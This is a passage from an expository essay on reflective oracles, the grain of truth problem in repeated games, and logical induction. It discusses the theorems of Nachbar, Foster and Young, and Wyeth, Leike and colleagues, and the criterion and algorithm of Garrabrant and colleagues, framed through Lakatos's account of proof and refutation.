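Wyeth and colleagues wanted to cover agents with more than two possible actions, but the looser definition was hard to extend. If a program should output one of three symbols but always runs for ever, an oracle can treat each symbol as having probability ½, and these probabilities add up to 1½. They therefore went back to single cutoffs, one for each symbol, and required them to add up to 1. They then had to redo both proofs, allowing only guesses that form a proper probability distribution in the fixed-point argument and adding checks to the search that the cutoffs can still add up to 1.

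**Terminology.** Leike and colleagues describe some probabilities as "lower semicomputable" on a machine with the oracle, meaning that the machine can approximate them from below. If a program flips coins but has no oracle, one can always approximate its output probabilities from below by going through all possible sequences of coin flips and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to a given output. This method assumes that the coin flips determine what the program does, which isn't true if the program also consults an oracle that answers at random. Wyeth and colleagues considered the old term potentially misleading for this reason. They call probabilities *O-sampled* if a program with oracle O produces outputs with those probabilities, and *O-estimable* if such a program can calculate them to any chosen precision.

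The change of terminology is the revision most like Seidel's work on uniform convergence, because it came from finding an assumption in a familiar proof that no longer held. The extension to more symbols fits Larvor's account of heuristic counterexamples, because the earlier theorem was true but didn't cover enough cases.

### Whether the definition bars a monster

The diagonal program D refuted the claim that an oracle could predict every program. The new definition of an oracle allows any answer when a program's probability is exactly at the threshold, as D's is. This can look like monster-barring, since it changes what counts as a correct answer so that D is no longer a counterexample.

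But D is still a program, and the existence theorem covers it. Barring D would mean saying that a program that asks about itself isn't a proper program, or that the oracle needn't answer questions about it. The exemption applies only when neither "above" nor "below" is true, so it never excuses a false answer. It also loses very little information, because thresholds on either side reveal D's probability to any desired precision.

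The theory of computation offers a precedent. Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) recalls that before Turing, people had good reason to doubt that one program could run all others. Suppose every program always gives an answer, and one program can compute f(i, n), the output of program number i on input n. Then f(n, n) + 1 is also computable, so some program, say number k, computes it. On input k, this program must output one more than its own output, which is impossible. The contradiction disappears if some programs never give an answer, because program k can then exist and run for ever on input k. With a reflective oracle, the troublesome program likewise still exists, but we give up the assumption that its output can be predicted with certainty.

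The definition also does well on the three questions for judging a revision. The proof shows where the freedom to randomise is needed. D's behaviour reverses when the oracle's answer does, which explains why only a mixture of answers can be consistent. The result covers programs that consult the same oracle, which a hierarchy of ever stronger oracles can't cover, and it leads to further results about games between equals. However, the definition doesn't fulfil the original hope of knowing what D will do on a particular occasion.

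The definition does exclude one kind of program, one that can read the oracle's exact odds. Such a program could ask about itself at p = ½, then output 0 if the odds of the answer 1 were at least ½, and output 1 otherwise. No reflective oracle could answer that question. Ordinary programs can't do this because each call gives them only a 0 or a 1, and repeated calls give only an estimate of the odds. Small changes in the odds therefore make only small changes to what a program is likely to do within any given number of steps. The fixed-point proof relies on this continuity, and logical induction imposes a similar condition on its traders.

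In the 2014 version for set theory, Fallenstein had to state such a condition explicitly, while in the version for programs it follows from how the programs use the oracle. This is lemma-incorporation, since the restriction comes from a step in the proof and explains why the excluded program causes trouble. The restriction still limits the result, because a program with both a reflective oracle and a way to solve the halting problem could compute a limit-computable oracle's probabilities and contradict its answers. A reflective oracle can predict programs as powerful as the ones that use it, but not more powerful ones.

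## The grain of truth problem in game theory

Reflective oracles allow programs of equal power to predict one another. Economists encountered the problem of mutual prediction in the early 1990s, when they asked whether rational players could learn each other's strategies just by playing a game repeatedly.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

A *strategy* is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next actions after every possible history of play. Strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Game theorists often assume that players are in equilibrium, but this assumption doesn't explain how players reach one.

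Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave an answer for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with probabilistic beliefs about the opponents' strategies. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each round and always do what is best given their beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict each other accurately. Because they respond optimally to these predictions, their play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

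The condition on the initial beliefs is called a *grain of truth*. It is hard to meet because a player who faces a rational opponent has to allow for the opponent's best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs have to allow for the player's best response in turn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that a player who expects the opponents to use strategies from the class also has a best response in the class.

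### A small class that works and larger ones that fail

Kalai and Lehrer's example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. Let g∞ be the strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Suppose a player is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies, which are called *grim triggers*.

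1. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect for ever, so the best response is to defect for ever too.
2. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so all the player has to decide is when to defect first.
3. A plan to defect first in round s, or sooner if the opponent does, is just gₛ.

The best response is therefore a grim trigger, whatever probabilities the player started with. If both players reason this way and neither rules out any grim trigger, they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever after some round.

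Leike and colleagues point out that the class stops working if one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Someone who thinks the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat can have reason to defect first and later go back to cooperating, and no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for beliefs to give each strategy positive probability. They can do that for only countably many strategies (as many as fit in a numbered list). Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, adds a diagonal argument. For any method of forecasting whether an opponent will play Left or Right, there is a strategy that plays Left whenever the method gives Left a probability of at most ½, and Right otherwise. Against that strategy, the forecast is always wrong by at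 least ½.

There are only countably many programs, so a player's beliefs can cover every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. But usually no program can carry out a best response to such beliefs. Nachbar proved in 1997 that this class of strategies does not solve the grain of truth problem for sufficiently impatient players, even if the programs may toss coins.

### Nachbar's theorem

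Nachbar showed that the problem is general. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. If they were right, both would learn the bias. But a player with these beliefs almost always prefers one side to the other and chooses it rather than tossing a coin, so both players are wrong about each other.

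The theorem says that, in many repeated games, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the set, each learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The set treats the players alike, and it contains simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't and that only takes actions the random one might have taken.
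- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response in the set.

The argument is easiest to follow for matching pennies.

1. Suppose the set contains a strategy s for the first player that never randomises. By symmetry, it contains a strategy for the second player that works out what s will do and shows the opposite.
2. Against this opponent, s loses every round, whereas tossing a fair coin would break even on average.
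3. By learnability, the first player would come to predict the opponent and see that s was a mistake. So s was never a best response to the first player's beliefs.
4. A strategy that randomises is a best response only if every unrandomised strategy it might end up following is one too. By purity, the set contains one of those, and step 3 rules it out.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), Nachbar called the opponent in step 1 an "evil twin" and replaced the conditions on the set with a weaker diversity condition. He also showed that the problem remains even if players accept strategies that are nearly best.

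### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without any conditions on the players' beliefs. Their players also play matching pennies, but for prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own taste for the prizes but not the opponent's. These tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before play starts.

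1. Suppose both players are good predictors and neither randomises. Then each knows what the other will show, and whoever is about to lose would switch. So at least one of them must randomise.
2. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If one player expects the other to show heads with probability 0.127, say, the first player's tastes must satisfy one exact equation.
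3. Predictions depend on the history of play, and there are only countably many finite histories, so there are only countably many such equations. Tastes drawn from a continuous range have probability zero of satisfying any of them.

Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future, which takes a much longer proof because the equations are no longer linear. If the range of possible tastes is narrow enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles near an equilibrium. The only restriction on how players learn is that they learn from observed actions. Heads and tails might still come up with equilibrium frequencies in the long run, but the players wouldn't be predicting each other.

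### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. They prove that this class meets the problem's requirements.

The class of strategies computed by programs with access to the oracle contains every computable strategy, because a program can ignore the oracle. The class is also countable, so beliefs can assign positive probability to every strategy in it. Some programs run forever on certain histories and never choose an action. The oracle fills in the missing choices, so each program on the list corresponds to a proper strategy.

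The next step is to show that beliefs about the strategies in the class can themselves belong to the class. A player who is unsure which strategy an opponent uses can average the strategies' predictions, giving each some positive weight. This average assigns probabilities to the opponent's next action after any history, so it is itself a strategy. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a strategy, called ζ, and prove that a program with the oracle can carry it out.

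That leaves the best response. Given beliefs such as ζ, a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each available action as closely as it likes. But if two actions are exactly equal in value, no finite amount of estimating will reveal this, and a program that waits to find out which is better will wait for ever. Leike and colleagues found a way round this. Suppose the actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1. Write a program that outputs 1 with probability

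½ (V(a) − V(b) + 1),

and ask the oracle whether this probability is above or below ½. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers "above" and the player chooses a. If b is better, the oracle answers "below" and the player chooses b. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is fine. The best response is therefore in the class.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. If all the programs are numbered, one strategy for choosing between 0 and 1 uses the oracle in round t to find which action program t is more likely to choose, then chooses the other. If program t never randomises, this strategy is certain to disagree with it in round t. Purity would require some unrandomised strategy in the class to take only actions that this one might take, and none does.

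Foster and Young's theorem fails to apply for a different reason. Wyeth and colleagues assume payoffs that a program can compute. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so a draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing one. Both theorems can therefore be true of the same players, Foster and Young's for almost all payoffs and Wyeth and colleagues' for all computable ones. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's handling of programs that never answer can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. A tiny change that made the payoffs uncomputable might therefore break the result.

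### Known and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues consider players who know the game, see each other's actions, believe that each opponent's strategy is ζ, and respond optimally. They prove that, with probability one, play eventually gets close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays close. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails at random with about equal probability, although the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomness.

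If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Their beliefs may allow for the truth, but they may explore too little to discover it. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what they are playing. One keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. Each thinks it very likely that any departure from this routine will mean no reward ever again. The first wins two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, so neither risks a change. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but never finds this out.

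*Thompson sampling*, proposed by William Thompson in 1933, adds the missing exploration. The player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates and picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response tends to 1. This holds in any computable game, including one long game that never repeats, and the players needn't know at the start that other players exist. Some versions of these strategies are limit-computable. The players may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise, so this equilibrium is weaker than one among players who know each other's strategies.

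### The correction

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein claimed "a formal solution" in the title of their 2016 paper and, in its abstract, a class of strategies that contains its own best responses. The theorem they gave as the solution concerns something slightly different, a class of *environments*. An environment is everything outside one agent, including the game and all the other players. According to the theorem, an agent with beliefs about which environment it is in has a best response that a program with the oracle can compute. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the solution in almost the same words. Leike and colleagues then wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players in a repeated game.

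Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The gap is in the step that was supposed to be immediate. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game and hold a separate belief about each opponent's strategy. Applying their theorem therefore requires a class of strategies rather than environments. It also requires a belief about that class that a program with the oracle can compute, since otherwise the best response to it might fall outside the class. Finally, one has to check that no player's beliefs rule out anything that could happen when all the players follow their best responses. The 2016 paper did not define the class or carry out these steps. Wyeth and colleagues do both, and the main thing they had to add is ζ.

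They made two smaller changes as well. They dropped the requirement, stated by Leike and colleagues, that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, because it is unnecessary. The corrected theorem also requires that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1 and that a program can compute them to any precision. Leike and colleagues had remarked that the sum could be less than 1, as it is under some standard ways of favouring simple programs, but a random draw in Thompson sampling can then fail to pick a hypothesis.

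Nobody found a counterexample to the 2016 claim about repeated games, and the conclusion survived. The episode therefore fits Feferman's description of progress, as a move from an inadequate proof to an adequate one, better than Lakatos's. But the repair also clarified which class the theorem was about and removed an unnecessary condition.

### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers have since used reflective oracles in theories of agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions instead of planning them, much as it predicts everything else. It then chooses the current action that looks best given that prediction. Their results rely on the agent's actual strategy being one of those it considers possible, but they didn't construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and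 colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. A technical condition on how the agent would behave in situations it never reaches remains unproved.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give agents beliefs about whole universes, which include the agents themselves. A reflective oracle supplies the grain of truth for a class that contains every computable universe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Both players defect in the Nash equilibrium of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but an agent of this kind can reasonably cooperate when it plays against an exact copy, because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

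Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. So a reflective oracle doesn't lead to Nash equilibrium by itself. Kalai and Lehrer's result also depends on players treating their own choices as no evidence about anyone else's.

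### Whether the shared oracle assumes coordination

Restricting players to a class of strategies can easily be exception-barring, as with the class of grim triggers. That class is safe, but it leaves out tit-for-tat only because tit-for-tat causes trouble. The class built with the oracle is much better motivated, because its definition doesn't mention payoffs or equilibria and it includes every strategy an ordinary program could carry out.

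Its failure to satisfy purity also has a good explanation. Nachbar defended purity by arguing that randomising makes a strategy more complicated, so a class that contains a randomised strategy should also contain a simpler version without the randomness. That is plausible for ordinary programs, but a program that tries to remove the randomness by querying the oracle about which action is likelier may get a random answer when the two are equally likely. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic best responses always exist, but that programs with the oracle typically can't compute them.

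The shared oracle is harder to defend. Nachbar concluded that players who can learn from each other and respond optimally must start with beliefs that contain "a certain kind of equilibrium assumption". Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, likewise describe Kalai and Lehrer's condition as a coordination assumption. Sharing a reflective oracle seems to bring in the same assumption. Reflective oracles can give different answers about ties and about programs that never stop. If two players used different ones, each might have a strategy that the other's beliefs ruled out, and the convergence theorem would no longer apply. In matching pennies, the oracle supplies the probability that an indifferent player chooses heads, and the opponent consults the same oracle to predict that player.

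Assuming a shared oracle is still much weaker than assuming an equilibrium. The players don't agree on strategies, and in the version for unknown games they don't even know that they have opponents. A shared oracle can also be defined without mentioning games, so the assumption doesn't restate the conclusion, as Policy Coordination nearly did in the work on self-trust. The theorem explains how players who agree on the answers to certain undetermined questions can come to agree on how to play, but not how they came to agree on those answers.

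Other approaches avoid the oracle by relaxing the requirements. Norman (2022) requires players to learn only optimal play, rather than any strategy in the class, and finds that this is possible in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only part of what an opponent does. These alternatives suggest that a common oracle is one way to solve the problem, but not the only way.

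Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. The assumption makes most sense for one agent predicting itself, and they suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture. Limit-computability helps only a little, because although two players could run the same program to approximate the same oracle, neither could tell when the program's answers had settled. If one player ran it for longer than the other, they might be relying on different answers.

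## Logical induction and its desiderata

A program can approximate a reflective oracle, but nobody running it can tell when its answers have settled. People with limited time to think about mathematics also have to rely on provisional answers. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for provisional answers given as changing probabilities for mathematical statements, and constructs an algorithm that meets it.

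### Why probability theory is not enough

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might sensibly say there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this answer. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7.

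The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014, among others, suggested relaxing the law until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before there is a proof.

### The list of desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata from the literature and traced most of them to earlier authors.

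| Desideratum | What it requires | Early discussion | Met by logical induction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program can calculate and refine the probabilities | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach a logically consistent set | Gaifman, 1964 | Yes |
| Approximate coherence | Related statements get roughly compatible probabilities before anyone has settled them | Good, 1950 | Yes |
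| Statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities match how often similar statements are true | Savage, 1967 | Yes |
| Calibration | About 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% are true | Pascal, 17th century | Yes |
| Non-dogmatism | No certainty without proof | Carnap, 1962 | Yes |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets some probability | Demski, 2012 | Yes |
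| Universal inductivity | Given enough time, predictions are as good as those of Solomonoff's ideal predictor | Solomonoff, 1964 | Yes |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| Introspection | A reasoner that knows something knows that it knows it | Hintikka, 1962 | Yes |
| Self-trust | A reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Hilbert, 1902 | Yes |
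| Approximate inexploitability | In practice, nobody can use bets to drain the reasoner's money | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 | Yes |
| Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a general claim approaches certainty as the reasoner checks all its instances | Gaifman, 1964 | No |
| Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | Aaronson, 2013 | No |
| Decision rationality | The reasoner can concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision | Savage, 1967 | No |
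| Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Cohen, 1990 | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known | Glymour, 1980 | Unclear |

Most of these requirements are decades older than the algorithm, but Garrabrant and colleagues compiled the list in the paper that announced their solution, when they already knew which requirements it met. They still included five that their algorithm fails or doesn't clearly meet.

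No method could meet all seventeen desiderata, because computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity are incompatible. Sawin and Demski's result about Hutter and colleagues' probabilities comes from a similar conflict between computability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and even a very weak form of coherence.

Demski's 2012 algorithm is computable and coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own, because it allows a program to assign probability 1 to both "this calculation yields 0" and "this calculation yields 1" until the calculation finishes.

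Earlier in 2016, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others proposed a stronger condition called *inductive coherence*. Among other things, it requires that if a program can quickly list sets of three statements, each containing exactly one provably true statement, the sum of the probabilities in each set approaches 1 as the list goes on. Logical induction implies this condition and much more. Two other MIRI reports from the same period tried to state the requirement about statistical patterns precisely.

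### The criterion

Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 defended the laws of probability with an argument about betting. They treated a person's probability for a statement as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet on it. If the person's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, on which they lose whatever happens. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that this standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the standard by limiting how long the bookmaker may think. Their definition has four parts.

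- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws any. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* is a program that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
- A *trader* produces a rule for each day that determines how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The amounts may depend on past and current prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in prices can't cause a sudden jump in the trade. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to write the rule for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n³.
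- A *plausible world* on day n labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world, namely its cash plus $1 for every share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for every such share it has sold and must pay out on.

A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, are bounded below but not above. This means the trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

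For example, suppose a share of a sentence φ and a share of its negation each cost $0.60. A trader who sells one of each receives $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the trader owes $1 and gains $0.20.

This trader would break the continuity rule if it sold one share of each whenever the prices added up to more than $1, and nothing otherwise. Instead, it can sell an amount equal to the excess, here 0.2 shares of each. It receives $0.24 and pays out $0.20, a gain of $0.04. If the prices stay the same, the trader gains $0.04n in n days without risking a loss, so it exploits the market. The sum of the two prices in a logical inductor must therefore approach $1. The trader's strategy doesn't depend on what φ means or how likely it is to be true.

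A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5 altogether. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm constructs one as follows.

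1. List all the efficient traders. The list consists of programs paired with polynomial time limits, and the algorithm cuts off any program that overruns its limit.
2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its trades so that it never loses more than $b in any plausible world. If a trader exploits the market, its losses have a limit, so one of its caps never takes effect.
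3. Combine all the versions into one supertrader. The version of trader number k with cap b gets weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and starts trading on day k. With these weights, the supertrader can never lose more than $2 altogether. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the supertrader does too.
4. On each day n, find prices at which the supertrader's trade gains at most $1/2ⁿ in any world. Its total gain is then always less than $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and no efficient trader does either.

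In step 4, the prices and the trades depend on each other. To resolve this circularity, we can define a rule that adjusts any list of trial prices. It raises each price by the number of shares the supertrader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but never goes above 1 or below 0. The rule is continuous because the trades vary continuously with prices, so L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the supertrader can buy only sentences that cost $1 and sell only sentences that cost $0, so it can't profit whatever turns out to be true. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough.

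For example, suppose a trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, so it sells when p is above 0.7. The rule changes every price p to p + (0.7 − p) = 0.7, so the fixed point is 0.7, and the trader doesn't trade at that price.

### Where continuity comes from

Suppose a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. The rule raises every price below 0.5 to 1 and lowers every other price to 0, so no price stays unchanged and the proof fails. For an ordinary sentence, this trader is only what Lakatos called a local counterexample. It breaks a step of the proof, but it may lose as often as it wins and so never exploit the market.

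Some sentences also make it a global counterexample. For each day n, Gödel's methods give a sentence χₙ that means "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, χₙ is true, and the trader has bought a share worth $1 for less than $0.50. If the price is 0.5 or more, χₙ is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least $0.50. It gains at least $0.50 at every possible price. To limit its risk, it can wait until the deductive process has settled one bet before it makes the next. This trader would exploit every market, so no logical inductors would exist if the definition allowed such traders.

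The continuity requirement is therefore a good example of lemma-incorporation. Garrabrant and colleagues say they required continuous trades "for precisely this purpose", meaning the use of Brouwer's theorem. The condition also explains the counterexample, which depends on the trader being able to tell 0.5 from a price slightly below it. Continuity in effect limits how precisely a trader can read the prices. Traders lose very little, because a continuous trader can imitate a sudden switch by changing its trade steeply over a tiny range of prices.

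Banning sentences that mention prices would have been exception-barring. It would also have ruled out some of the most interesting theorems, which are about what a logical inductor believes about itself.

However, only this part of the criterion is a proof-generated concept. Hacking and Eells had the idea of weakening the Dutch book argument while thinking about reasoners, not while working toward an existence proof. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience, and they note that stricter limits on traders would give weaker inductors that run faster. The history also differs from that of uniform convergence, since they published the definition with continuity already in it, and no mathematician had to repair an earlier version.

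### A sentence about its own price

With continuous traders, sentences like χₙ do have a stable price. Let the sentence for day n be "my price on day n is below 0.8". If the price were 0.7 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying true sentences at 0.7. If it were 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep selling false ones at 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 0.8.

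Each sentence is still either true or false, depending on which side of 0.8 its price falls. But the price is so close to 0.8 that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. To them, the sentence looks 80% likely to be true, which makes 0.8 a fair price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you come to doubt it, you have a reason to believe it.

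A reflective oracle handles the similar program D by answering at random. A logical inductor needs no randomness, because its prices are the output of an ordinary program. It only requires that efficient traders cannot predict the last digits of the price.

### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to meet only two of the desiderata, computability and inexploitability. The other ten follow, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also reports. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some property, a particular trader could exploit the market.

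**Convergence.** The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could forever buy a share low and sell it high, gaining at least $0.20 each time. A trader that bought ten shares in one cycle, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after would also profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share.

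**Coherence in the limit** means that the limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. Provable sentences have a price of 1, refutable sentences have a price of 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

**Learning ahead of proof.** If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but each run takes longer than the last. For large n, the market still gives the nth case a price near 1 by day n, long before the deductive process confirms it. The prices of the three separate outputs also add up to about 1, as approximate coherence requires, even while nobody knows which output is right.

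**Statistical patterns and calibration.** If no efficient method can predict a sequence of increasingly remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 along that sequence. More generally, if sentences keep receiving prices near 0.8 and the proportion of them that are true converges, the limit is near 80%.

The proportion of true sentences doesn't always converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is about 0.5. But after a block of a billion true sentences, nearly every sentence priced at 0.5 so far is true. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes back close to the price infinitely often.

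**Non-dogmatism** means that a sentence's price doesn't approach 0 if the theory can't refute it. Otherwise a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below $0.50, another when it fell below $0.25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, and in some plausible world all its shares would pay out. Even a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory, keeps some positive probability if it is consistent. The prices also predict sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor, up to a constant factor.

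**Conditional probabilities and introspection.** Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, so all these theorems apply to it too. A logical inductor also eventually assigns accurate prices to claims about its own current prices, except when a price is extremely close to the boundary stated in the claim.

**Self-trust** means, roughly, that the probability the market now gives a sentence, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least p. For example, conditional on a later price above 0.95, the sentence's probability now is at least about 0.95, even if the sentence looks unlikely today.

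The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The gradual weight is necessary because of sentences like "my price on that later day will be below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so deferring to that price would be a mistake.

An agent that reasons by proof can't in general accept "if I will prove φ, then φ". Self-trust is a version of that principle for degrees of belief that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. But self-trust concerns only beliefs, since a logical inductor doesn't act or build successors.

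### What stays out of reach

A logical inductor for Peano Arithmetic fails Gaifman inductivity on the question of whether Peano Arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. But its probability for the general claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the theory can neither prove nor refute that claim. Since Gaifman inductivity conflicts with other desiderata on the list, leaving it unmet seems reasonable.

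The failure of decision rationality is more of a problem for anyone who wants to build an agent, because nobody can direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture or one that a decision depends on.

The algorithm is also extremely slow. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences that the supertrader might trade. Each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They hope the theory will lead to practical methods, as Solomonoff's theory did.

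A faster algorithm would still have the problem that almost all the guarantees are about the long run. One can take a logical inductor, set all its prices to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days. If φ and its negation both cost $0.60 for the first thousand days, a trader who sells 0.2 shares of each every day makes only a finite gain of $40. Therefore, no finite record of prices can show that a market fails the criterion.

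No program can calculate how long to wait before the prices of theorems can be relied on. Such a program would have to give, for every sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable.

1. Given a sentence φ, search for a proof of it. At the same time, look for a margin ε and a day after the calculated one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε.
2. If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds, and the search for a low price never does.
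3. If φ isn't provable, non-dogmatism keeps its price below some number less than 1, so the search for a low price succeeds.
4. One of the two searches always finishes, so together they would determine whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do.

The limit on traders' computing time is essential too. A trader with unlimited time could calculate the remote digits of π and buy only the true sentences at $0.10 each. Svozil's *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves similar results about asset prices in general, though not about logical induction. If a known program generates a price that changes every day, another program can profit from every change. Conversely, for any trading program that gives exact orders, there is a computable series of prices on which it never makes an overall gain. These prices depend on the trader, whereas a logical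 inductor has a single series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

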